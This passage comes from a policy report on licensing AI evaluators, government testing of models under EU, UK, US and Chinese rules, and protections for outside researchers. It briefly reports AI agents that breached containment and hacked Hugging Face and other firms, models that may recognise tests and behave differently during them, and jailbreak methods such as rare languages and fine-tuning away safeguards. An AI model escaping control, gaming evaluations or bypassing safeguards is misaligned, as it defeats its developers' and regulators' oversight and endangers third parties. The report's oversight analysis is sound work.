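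Because an IVO's judgement would matter so much, the bill requires far more from applicants than either California law. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue the licences. Each applicant would submit a plan describing its benchmarks and methods, and how it would keep those methods up to date with the technology. The plan would also explain how the applicant would prescribe corrective action and check that the developer carried it out, and would list the subcontractors it would use and its staff's technical qualifications. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan was adequate.

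The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if its plan turned out to be misleading, if it departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work, or if it lost its independence. Two other grounds are less usual. An IVO would lose its licence if advances in technology made its methods obsolete, even if it had done nothing wrong. It would also lose its licence if models it had verified failed to keep risk acceptable, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This exception would give IVOs a strong reason to report problems in writing.

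The IVO would decide how often to report, but would have to do so at least every six months. It would have to send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't ask for changes before the government saw it. The developer would then have 14 days to explain what it will do about any recommendations, and the IVO would have seven more days to give its opinion on whether that is enough. If the IVO later decided that new information undermined the report's conclusions, it would have to send a supplementary report within seven days.

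The bill's section on IVOs sets fines for developers but none for IVOs. It would also protect licensed IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, with an exception for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. The threat of losing their licence would therefore have to be IVOs' main incentive to be careful.

### Virginia's study

Virginia nearly became the first state with a licence of this kind. The Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 797* (2026), as Delegate Cliff Hayes introduced it in January, would have required every IVO in the state to hold a licence from the Virginia Information Technologies Agency. Applicants would have proposed their own definition of an acceptable level of each risk, and the agency could have licensed them for some risks and not others. An IVO would have lost its licence if a model it had verified caused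 the kind of harm the IVO was meant to prevent.

None of this became law. The enacted text, in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), directs a legislative commission on technology and science to study whether a framework for IVOs is feasible and to report by November 1, 2026. The commission has to consider licensing, and which agency could run it, only if it recommends a framework. Fathom (2026), an organisation that promotes the IVO model, welcomed the law as a first for any state and reported votes of 84 to 14 and 40 to 0. That broad support was for a study, which is much less controversial than a licence. The Transparency Coalition expects Virginia legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study goes as intended.

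Finding a competent licensor may be difficult. In October 2026, *Virginia IT agency is ‘falling short’ in AI oversight, state watchdog warns* (Mirshahi, 2026) reported a watchdog's finding that Virginia had unclear rules on AI and no guidance on assessing its risks. Hayes's original bill would have put the agency responsible for these failings in charge of IVOs. An agency that struggles to oversee AI inside its own government is poorly placed to judge whether a specialist firm's tests are sound.

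### Notified bodies and ISO certificates

The European Union already has a form of licensing for private certifiers. Each member state authorises "notified bodies" to check certain products before sale, and can restrict, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The EU AI Act extends this system to only some of the AI systems it classes as high-risk.

Where AI is part of a product that already needs an outside check, such as many medical devices, a notified body examines the AI as part of that check. For most of the other high-risk uses in the act, including hiring, education and credit scoring, the company assesses itself. For biometrics, such as systems that identify people by their faces at a distance, a company can choose between assessing itself and using a notified body if it has fully applied the EU's official technical standards. If it hasn't, or if the standards don't exist yet, it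 must use a notified body. Makers of general-purpose models do not need a notified body to assess the model itself, so the scheme largely misses the developers that the US bills address.

Most of these duties have not yet begun. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in 2026, postponed the rules for the listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. When the European Commission proposed the delay, it cited late technical standards and member states' slowness in setting up the authorities and certifiers that the system needs. A licensing scheme can evidently delay the rules that depend on it.

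A private system of certification has moved faster. In 2023 the standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, which specifies how an organisation should manage AI, including who is responsible for risks and how the organisation reviews its own performance. Private certifiers audit companies against it. A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets out the competence and procedures those certifiers need, and national accreditation bodies can check the certifiers. Anthropic obtained a 42001 certificate in January 2025 from Schellman, an audit firm with US accreditation.

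This system already provides much of what supporters of licensing ask for, because someone outside the industry vets the auditors. But the certificate covers how the company is managed, and a company with orderly procedures could still release a dangerous model. The Illinois audit has a similar limit, though it does test the company against commitments about catastrophic risk.

### An auditor of auditors

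A licence application shows what an evaluator plans to do, but officials can only judge the quality of its work by looking at finished audits. Some proposals therefore include an "auditor of auditors", a public body that regularly inspects evaluators and re-examines a sample of their work. The usual model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after Enron's collapse to inspect the firms that audit listed companies.

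California's registry has no such inspections. Under AB 1405, the agency may investigate when it receives a report of misconduct, which anyone can file online. But the auditor's report goes to the client, and the act does not require either of them to publish it. A developer that received a lenient audit has no reason to complain, and outsiders may never see enough to know that they should. The auditor's own staff are left as the most likely source of reports, and the act protects employees who report violations. The agency must keep misconduct reports and share them with other agencies where enforcement requires it, but it does not have to publish them, so a company choosing an auditor from the registry might not learn that the firm had already drawn many complaints.

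The FRONTIER bill comes closer to the idea. The Under Secretary could order a new assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings, and could ask to see the full report and its supporting material. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how many IVOs there were, whether they could meet demand and how independent they were of the AI industry. But the bill does not set a schedule of inspections, so how closely IVOs were checked would depend largely on how often the Under Secretary used these powers.

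The technology policy think tank interface wants the European Commission's AI Office to accredit and actively oversee evaluators of general-purpose models. It argues that developers would share sensitive information more willingly with evaluators they could trust to protect it. Accreditation might therefore improve evaluators' access as well as their competence.

Regular inspection of evaluators matters more in AI than in many other trades because accidents are a poor guide to an evaluator's quality. If a restaurant inspector misses dirty kitchens, people will soon get food poisoning, but an IVO that misses a catastrophic risk might go for years without any visible consequence. Waiting for harm before revoking a licence, as the original Virginia bill would have done, would therefore catch few bad evaluators in time.

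### Whether licensing is premature

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, still opposed SB 813 two weeks before it was signed. In a letter to Senator McNerney at that point, BSA (2026) argued that California was designing a system for approving auditors before it had decided which uses of AI need an audit or what the audit should examine. State approval might then favour whichever methods existed first.

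BSA also called the criteria thin because the bill did not require applicants to have a minimum amount of experience, a record of similar work, recognised accreditation or independently validated methods. Customers and courts might still take a state designation as proof of quality. BSA wanted California to rely on international standards and accreditation instead, and to require companies to run risk management programmes and do their own impact assessments of high-risk systems.

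The association did not represent the views of all its members. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had backed both California bills. Large developers may find state-recognised evaluators easier to deal with, and a law that does not require them to hire any poses little risk to them.

Some people who favour outside evaluation share the concern about timing. The UK government considered accrediting AI assurance firms and concluded in 2025 that the market was not yet mature enough. Firms offer such different services that common requirements would be hard to write. The government chose to start with a voluntary code of ethics and a list of the skills the work requires, and to consider professional certification or registration afterwards. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil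 liberties group, says tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know are still notoriously hard to build.

Still, some criteria don't depend on mature science. Officials can find out whether an auditor owns shares in a developer, or worked for it last year, without knowing the best way to test a model for deception. So the case for screening evaluators for independence now is stronger than the case for approving their methods.

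BSA's two main complaints, that the bill is premature and that it is too thin, also conflict with each other. If methods are still changing, legislators would be unwise to write detailed ones into a statute. SB 813 instead leaves the details to an agency that must consult working groups, review its criteria regularly, and align them with existing professional standards where practicable. This addresses the first complaint fairly well but postpones the second. The final act still has none of the minimum qualifications that BSA listed. The agency must consider whether applicants are competent and independent, but the designation will be meaningful only if the agency turns those considerations into firm requirements.

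The argument for waiting is also weaker now, because Illinois will require audits from January 2028, even if there is still no agreement on who is qualified to do them. California's criteria are due on the same day.

### Would licensing produce more evaluators or fewer?

Algorithm auditing was a small field when researchers first tried to map it. In *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini identified 438 people and 189 organisations that audited algorithms or did closely related work, surveyed 152 people and interviewed ten industry leaders. They recommended compulsory independent audits against clear standards, and formal evaluation of auditors, possibly with accreditation.

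By 2025 the UK government had counted more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, employing an estimated 12,500 people. That figure overstates the number of independent evaluators, because third-party firms make up a relatively small part of the market. Assurance firms told the government that they struggled to find staff with the full range of skills they needed. People who can examine a frontier developer's defences against biological misuse must be even rarer.

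Official approval could increase the supply of evaluators. A new firm without a reputation could show customers its approval, and students could see evaluation as a career worth training for. The UK government expects professional certification to attract customers and recruits for these reasons. Interface proposes adding competitions, grants and other public funding, which seems wise because evaluators also need money for computers and salaries.

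Approval can also drive evaluators away. The UK government cites a 2021 survey on the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products. Certification took six months to a year on average, and many firms opted out because of the cost. In 2017, the EU adopted stricter rules for medical devices that required notified bodies to qualify again. Too few had enough capacity as the deadlines approached, and in 2023 the EU gave makers of older devices until as late as 2028 to obtain new certificates, partly to avoid shortages in hospitals.

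The FRONTIER bill could have the same problem. Many of the people best able to assess a frontier developer have worked for one, or work for organisations that developers pay. If the Under Secretary read "independence from the artificial intelligence industry" strictly, few existing evaluators would qualify. Only a handful of companies are likely to be "very large", so an IVO would have few possible clients from which to recover the cost of getting a licence. The bill lets an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists, who would have to meet the same rules on conflicts and qualifications but would not have to prepare a full plan of their own. For example, a large professional firm could hold the licence and hire a small laboratory to test for biological risks.

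Under the bill, a very large developer would also not have to retain an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one with room for a client. That is fair, since developers can't hire an IVO before one is available. But if the licensing standard were so high that nobody met it, the companies with the most powerful models would have no IVO and would need only the yearly compliance audit.

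California's laws carry less risk of a shortage of evaluators. AB 1405 limits registration fees to the reasonable cost of running the scheme, and SB 813 allows universities and nonprofits to become IVOs. Because IVO designation is voluntary, a strict standard would not stop other evaluators from working. The New York bills would make accreditation compulsory only after a delay, so the state could learn from completed reports before it had to turn anyone away.

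## The case for testing by public authorities

Anyone who licenses evaluators has to judge their work, which takes people who could run the tests themselves. Some governments have hired such people to test models directly, though these governments' legal powers differ greatly. The European Commission can order a developer to hand over a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. British and US testers need the developer's agreement, while Chinese officials can keep a chatbot off the market.

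### Why a government might test models itself

An auditor who reports a serious fault may lose the client. The state funds a public tester, so it can publish an unwelcome result and still pay its staff. But a public tester that needs the developer's permission to test still has some reason to be tactful. Public testers have the full advantage only where the law also gives them a right of access.

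Governments also have knowledge that private evaluators lack. To find out whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester has to recognise a correct answer, and much of the relevant information is classified. For this reason, Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, began testing Claude models in a classified setting in 2024. Intelligence agencies also keep some hacking methods secret. A private firm can hire people with security clearances, but only the state can grant those clearances or release classified material.

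A state can also punish a developer that refuses to open its systems. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI decided what the investigators from METR and Redwood Research could see. An official with a legal right of access would not have had to accept those limits.

The first argument against public testing is that specialists are scarce and developers pay them far more than ministries do. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) described the Commission's unit for the most capable models as small and the pool of qualified outside evaluators as "thinner still". He cited a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

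Ministers can also change what a public tester looks for. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The office that tests American companies' models now also has the job of guarding American technology against "burdensome" regulation by foreign governments.

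Governments buy and promote AI too. On the day it renamed the institute, the British government signed an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. Its July 2025 agreement with OpenAI covered public services, investment in data centres and sharing information with the institute. A damning test result would now embarrass the ministry that made the deal. The EU's AI Office has a milder conflict of the same kind because it both promotes innovation and enforces the rules. This doesn't prove that any public tester has softened a finding, but it does mean that public funding removes only one source of pressure. None of these bodies is as legally independent of ministers as many central banks are.

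### When the European Commission may evaluate a model

Article 92 of the AI Act empowers the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, to evaluate general-purpose models. The office may do so on two grounds and must consult the AI Board, where the member states sit (Future of Life Institute, *Article 92*).

One ground for evaluating a model is a suspected breach of the act. The office must first ask the developer for documents and information, and it may evaluate the model only if the answers are insufficient. For example, if a developer reports that its model failed every test of hacking ability, but the documents don't show how hard the testers tried to get good performance from it, the office could run the tests itself.

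The other ground is to investigate a systemic risk at EU level from one of the most capable models. The office doesn't have to show that the paperwork was inadequate. It may act "in particular" after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of outside experts, so it can also act without one, although Christoph describes such an alert as the trigger.

Neither ground creates a routine check. Developers can sell a model in Europe without waiting for the AI Office to test it, and they arrange the outside testing in the Code of Practice themselves. The act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A company could argue that a model it uses only internally is outside the office's authority, which is a problem because the Hugging Face break-in began inside a developer's own test.

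Developers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have longer to comply, generally until August 2, 2027, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog. Until then, the office will find it hard to justify evaluating one of these models by citing a suspected breach.

### What access it can demand

Article 92 mentions access through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains the details. It took effect on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

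The Commission must issue a decision that names the tools and components it wants and sets a deadline. It can ask for the source code, the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the means to inspect and change the system's state while the model is running. It can request all the access the developer's employees have, and more. It can also specify a minimum speed and capacity, so that a developer can't comply by offering a connection too slow for thousands of test runs.

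These powers go well beyond what most outside evaluators get. A tester with the weights could retrain the model to remove its safeguards and see what a thief could do with it. Testers could also examine the model's internal state for signs that it recognises tests and behaves differently during them.

The Commission may also require the developer to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the developer could read the test questions in the logs and train its next model to answer them. Without logs, however, the developer will struggle to reproduce a result it disputes, and its security staff will be unable to fully monitor outsiders handling its most valuable files. The regulation allows this measure only as far as needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation.

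Refusing access is itself an offence. Under *Article 101* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently withholds access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for a company with a turnover below €500 million, and €600 million for one with a turnover of €20 billion. Illinois, by comparison, can seek at most $1 million for a first violation of its audit law, whatever the company's size.

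### Independent experts and the scientific panel

The AI Office can appoint independent experts to do the testing instead of using its own staff. These experts work for the Commission, not the developer. The European Commission's regulation provides three ways to find them: a public call, which can also produce a standing list; direct appointment of members of the scientific panel; and the EU's ordinary procedures for buying services.

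Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources the expert shares with a developer, and any contracts the expert has had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. None of these ties automatically disqualifies an expert. A firm that tested a model for OpenAI in spring could evaluate one for the Commission the following winter, if the Commission were satisfied of its independence. A flat ban would be simpler, but it would exclude many of the few people able to do the work.

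The developer can object in writing to an expert but has no veto. The Commission may dismiss an expert whose independence is in serious doubt, who fails to protect confidential information, or whom the developer has "manifestly and unequivocally" shown to be unqualified. This nearly reverses the usual arrangement, in which the developer chooses the evaluator and outsiders object afterwards.

The scientific panel's second job is to warn the AI Office about dangerous models. The Commission appointed the panel's members in June 2026 to serve in a personal capacity. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, names Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that on November 23 the panel was still settling the scope of its first work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and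 loss of control. So the experts the Commission can appoint fastest are only beginning to organise their work.

### From evaluation to fine

If the AI Office finds a breach, the Commission can open formal proceedings. It then sends the developer its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a written reply of no more than 50 pages, not counting evidence. The developer can ask to see the file. Confidential material from other companies goes only to named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, who may not pass it on. Article 101 of the AI Act lets the EU's Court of Justice cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

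The Commission has five years from the conduct in question to impose a fine. Each step in an investigation restarts that period, normally up to a total of ten years. The Commission can reopen a closed case if the developer breaks a binding commitment or if the risks from the model change significantly.

Fines come long after the event, so the power to stop a release matters more in an emergency. Under the European Commission's regulation, officials can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before any proceedings begin. They can do this only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the act protects, and evidence that on its face shows an infringement. A model that seems dangerous but breaks no rule would not qualify. Once a model is on sale, the Commission can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall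 it.

Neither Article 92 nor the regulation requires the Commission to publish an evaluation's findings, while the rules on confidentiality are long and detailed. A developer might pass or fail a government test without its customers learning that the test took place.

### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office gained these powers on August 2, 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as the preferred first step, with formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

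The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety duties. The office also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

Then it turned to the year's security incidents. After a special meeting on October 9, the scientific panel contributed questions to requests that the office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. The office asked about every case in which their models had breached containment, including whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed as a result. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as the first test of the new powers. Constantin (2026) wrote in *‘AI must remain under human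 direction’* that lawyers disputed whether the act applied to the incidents at all.

By December 6 the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open as early as that month, over agents that had hacked Hugging Face and three other firms. The Commission had not announced an evaluation under Article 92. The strongest legal right of access in any of these jurisdictions has so far led only to an exchange of letters, so nobody yet knows how well it works when a developer resists.

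Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reported criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement in early October, but two months of enforcement is little time to judge a regulator. Christoph notes that when the Commission began enforcing its law on large online platforms in 2023, it opened cases within months but issued no fines in those cases in the first year. The law also partly determines the order of steps here, because the office can't evaluate a model for a suspected breach until it has asked for information and found the answers inadequate.

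The AI Office is looking at a less confrontational kind of access. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites proposals for a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. One of its questions is whether a regulator such as the AI Office should grade these evaluators.

### Testing by agreement in the United Kingdom and the United States

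The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has probably tested more frontier models than any other public body. It had evaluated more than 30 by December 2025, and its own technical staff do much of the testing. But no statute gives it a right of access to models, so it relies on agreements that developers can decline to renew.

Governments can evidently persuade developers to let them test models, but the developers decide when. Leading developers agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 that governments should test their models, yet in April 2024 Politico reported that most had still not let the British institute do so before release. Access improved later that year, and the British and US institutes tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before launch.

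The institute can't block a release. It said at the outset that it was not a regulator and would not declare any system safe. It gives its findings to the developer and publishes some of them. Its reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 named the models, but results from May 2024 identified five models only by colours. Those results showed that the models were easy to trick into harmful answers, but readers couldn't tell who had made them.

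In the United States, CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards and has no power to license AI. CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to major models before and after release. Like the British institute, CAISI can advise a developer to delay a launch but can't order a delay.

Some of CAISI's most detailed public findings under its new name concern a foreign competitor. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for US models. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so CAISI could run these tests without permission. The result may well be right, but an office with a duty to promote American AI has an obvious interest in that result. Readers would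 have more reason to trust CAISI if it published equally detailed criticism of American models.

Voluntary testing has the advantage that developers talk more freely to people who can't fine them. A company may show an unfinished model to a helpful institute but hide it from a regulator. The Commission's preference for dialogue seems to rest on similar reasoning, but unlike a voluntary institute, the Commission can use enforcement powers if dialogue fails.

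### A US bill for compulsory testing

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed giving the US government that option in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. The department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, so it has classified knowledge and very large computers. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and hand over whatever the department asked for, including code and weights.

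The bill would prohibit a developer from releasing such a model without taking part in the programme and supplying the material, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day for violations. The developer would not have to pass a test, so it could cooperate fully, get an alarming result and still release the model. Congress would receive the findings and a proposal for permanent oversight, and could decide later whether to require a good result.

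Congress has not passed the bill, and it will lapse with the current term in early January 2027 unless its supporters reintroduce it. The FRONTIER bill, which faces the same deadline, would leave the main assessment to licensed private organisations and let officials repeat it. As of December 2026, no federal law requires a government test before a model is released.

### China's approval before public launch

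China already requires official approval for many public AI services. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers of services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people to complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, this covers most public chatbots.

The developer does the first round of testing itself or hires a firm to do it. A technical document from February 2024, which later became the basis for a national standard, sets the requirements. The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it ought to refuse. It may refuse no more than 5% of a third set that it ought to answer, so a developer can't pass with a chatbot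 that refuses everything.

Provincial officials then review the paperwork and question the model themselves through test accounts. If they are satisfied, they send the case to the national regulator for a final decision. A service that fails can't lawfully launch to the public. The regulator had approved 346 services by the end of March 2025. It publishes the names of approved services and their providers, but not the test results or the reasons for a refusal.

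This is the strongest power over release in the four jurisdictions, but power alone doesn't make an evaluation independent. The first category of risk in the technical document is content that violates "core socialist values", which includes calls to overthrow the state. When officials delay a model, outsiders can't tell whether it was dangerous or only criticized the government. The regime also covers only services offered to the public in mainland China, so a developer could use a far more capable model internally without filing anything.

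Still, hundreds of services have passed through the Chinese system and Chinese developers have remained competitive, which counters the common objection that compulsory testing holds developers back. However, the tests mostly check what a chatbot says, which is much quicker than seriously examining whether a model could help build a weapon or escape its developer's control.

### Joint testing and countries without control

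Most countries have neither a legal power to compel access nor a large testing institute, so several have tried to share the work of testing. Adan and colleagues examined the three joint exercises published by the international network of AI safety institutes: a pilot in November 2024, an exercise on languages and cybersecurity in February 2025, and one on AI agents in July 2025. The network's members were nine national institutes and the EU AI Office. The United States missed the last exercise, so the researchers coded 29 combinations of institute and exercise.

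For each combination, the researchers recorded whether the institute led the work, added new tasks or measures, or only translated, annotated and analysed. They also recorded whether it ran any models. They classed an institute that led as a "lead", one that ran models without leading as "executing", and one with any other recorded role as "contributing". Seven of the 29 records are blank because the pilot's report named only its three leaders.

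| Institute | Pilot, November 2024 | Languages and cybersecurity, February 2025 | AI agents, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Lead | Lead | Lead |
| United Kingdom | Lead | Lead | Lead |
| United States | Lead | Contributing | Absent |
| Japan | Blank | Lead | Contributing |
| Australia | Blank | Executing | Executing |
| France | Blank | Contributing | Executing |
| South Korea | Blank | Contributing | Executing |
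| EU AI Office | Blank | Contributing | Executing |
| Canada | Blank | Contributing | Contributing |
| Kenya | Blank | Contributing | Contributing |

Every institute that led a joint exercise also ran models in it. The EU AI Office is unusual because it ran cybersecurity tests written by others in July 2025 but has no recorded part in designing any joint tests. Its powers, which include demanding a developer's source code, began a year later, and it may have learned a good deal since the tests.

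Kenya contributed to the second and third exercises but relied on Singapore to run the tests. In the second, Singapore ran the multilingual tests, which used more than 6,000 translated prompts, and Kenyan staff annotated and analysed the Kiswahili answers. In the third, Kenya wrote ten new tasks. Singapore ran them on its own platform, supplied the marking guides and led the analysis. France, the only other institute outside the leadership to contribute new tasks, also ran tests of its own.

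Control over marking mattered in the third exercise. Automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 41% of results, depending on the scoring model, and disagreement was usually among the highest for Kiswahili. Kenyan reviewers were best placed to notice when the scorer had misread a Kiswahili answer, but they had the least control over the tools and no documented way to change the scorer and rerun the test. The study can't show that this division of labour caused the errors.

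Neither developers' control over access nor the price of computers fully explains why some institutes led the tests and others didn't. The pilot tested Llama 3.1 405B, and the multilingual tests used Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. The weights of all three are public, so no developer had to grant special access. Llama and Mistral Large need expensive hardware, but Gemma can run on a single high-end chip. This fits the view of Adan and colleagues that national wealth matters, but so does the way the institutes divided the work. Their evidence is limited, because the published reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than anyone else's, and Kenya may have chosen its role.

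Adan and colleagues propose that each participant should get models and computing power directly, lead at least one family of tests, including its scoring, and keep the right to reuse what it helped build. They also propose written, multi-year access terms and automated scorers that have been checked in each language. According to the public record, Kenya's part in the third exercise did not fully meet any of these conditions. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, so its most visible gap is computers. Buying them would let Kenya rerun a doubtful test but would not give it a say in how the next joint exercise defines harm.

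## The case for disclosure duties and legal protection for outside researchers

Academics, journalists, artists and hobbyists can also test AI products on their own initiative, without the approval that hired auditors, licensed evaluators and government testers receive. Supporters of this approach argue that a large, varied group of unpaid researchers will find flaws that a single hired auditor misses. These researchers need information to check, which disclosure laws can supply, and protection from bans and lawsuits. California and New York have passed disclosure laws, but protection for researchers still depends largely on the companies they investigate.

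### What outsiders find

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, list flaws that outsiders found in models already on sale. (Red teaming means attacking a system to expose its weaknesses.) Some researchers got past safeguards by using languages that are rare in training data. Others used a developer's own customisation service to train the safeguards out of a model without the developer noticing. Reid Southen, an artist who co-wrote the paper, helped show that the image generator Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem".

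These cases show that outsiders find real flaws, but not that a hired auditor would have missed them, because no auditor tested the same models for comparison. Still, few audit teams include both a film artist and a Zulu speaker, and a developer can't steer a crowd towards easy questions as it can steer its own research programmes. The paper reports a "strong impression" among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees made it easier to get into the company's programmes.

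### What California and New York make developers publish

California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the act, sets out what developers must provide and who can see it.

| What the developer must provide | Which developers | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier AI framework, reviewed at least yearly | Large frontier developers | The public |
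| A report on each new model, with its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions | All frontier developers | The public |
| In the same report, summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent of third-party involvement | Large frontier developers | The public |
| Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | Large frontier developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
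| Notice of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | All frontier developers | The same office, which sends legislators and the governor a yearly anonymised summary from 2027 |

The framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and its defences against them. An outsider can therefore compare the public framework with the public report on a new model. If the company promises in its framework to have outsiders test every model before release, but the report mentions no such testing, she has found a discrepancy without needing access to the model. The state might also want to investigate, because the act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. She can also try to repeat a published test on the released model, if the summary gives enough detail.

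The duty to report the "extent" of third-party involvement is loose. A developer could apparently comply by writing that an outside firm advised on its biological tests, without naming the firm, describing its access or publishing its conclusions. A developer that involved no third parties could say so and still comply. Developers may also make redactions needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

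New York's governor signed the state's version, the RAISE Act, in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the required frameworks and transparency reports as identical to California's, including the line on third-party evaluators, so researchers will learn little beyond what California's law already makes public. New York also creates an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services and gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies that only build on other firms' models are not frontier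 developers. The maker of a medical chatbot that runs on another company's model would not have to publish anything under the act.

SB 53 does not require an outside audit, and neither does the final RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Legislators cut an audit clause from SB 53 that would not have applied until 2030. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that the delay would give a "nascent industry" of auditors time to grow. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, warns that without outside verification the state may enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. The Illinois audit is meant to fill this gap.

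The two laws also give outsiders no right to test a model and no protection if they do. Any member of the public can report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, but the term covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their developers in especially dangerous ways. Finding a wording that defeats a chatbot's safeguards does not by itself qualify.

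### How a researcher gets into trouble

A graduate student who tests whether clever wording will make a chatbot write hate speech may break her contract with the company on her first serious attempt. To get an account, she must accept the company's terms of service, which include its rules on acceptable use. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and other developers prohibited many of the methods that safety researchers use, such as bypassing safeguards. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) compared five companies' terms and found that all five had rules against abusing the platform, which often covered breaching safeguards and evading bans.

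The company might then close her account, which would halt any other research she does with that model. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars. It also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open new accounts. Longpre and colleagues found evidence of an appeals process at only three of the seven companies they examined.

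A lawsuit is less likely, but would be much more expensive. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorisation or goes beyond the access it has granted. It is unsettled whether tricking a chatbot counts. OpenAI has already alleged in court that the *New York Times*'s research into its model was a hack, when it sought to have the newspaper's copyright lawsuit dismissed.

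The same act carries criminal penalties. Since 2022 the Department of Justice has told federal prosecutors to decline cases against good-faith security research. But the policy expressly creates no enforceable rights, as noted in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, an August 2026 review from disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for hackers who report flaws. The policy also doesn't stop companies from suing, and a test for hate speech may not count as "security" research.

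Copyright law is the least obvious risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits circumventing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. The US Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years, and in October 2024 it rejected one for research into the trustworthiness of AI (IPWatchdog, *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024).

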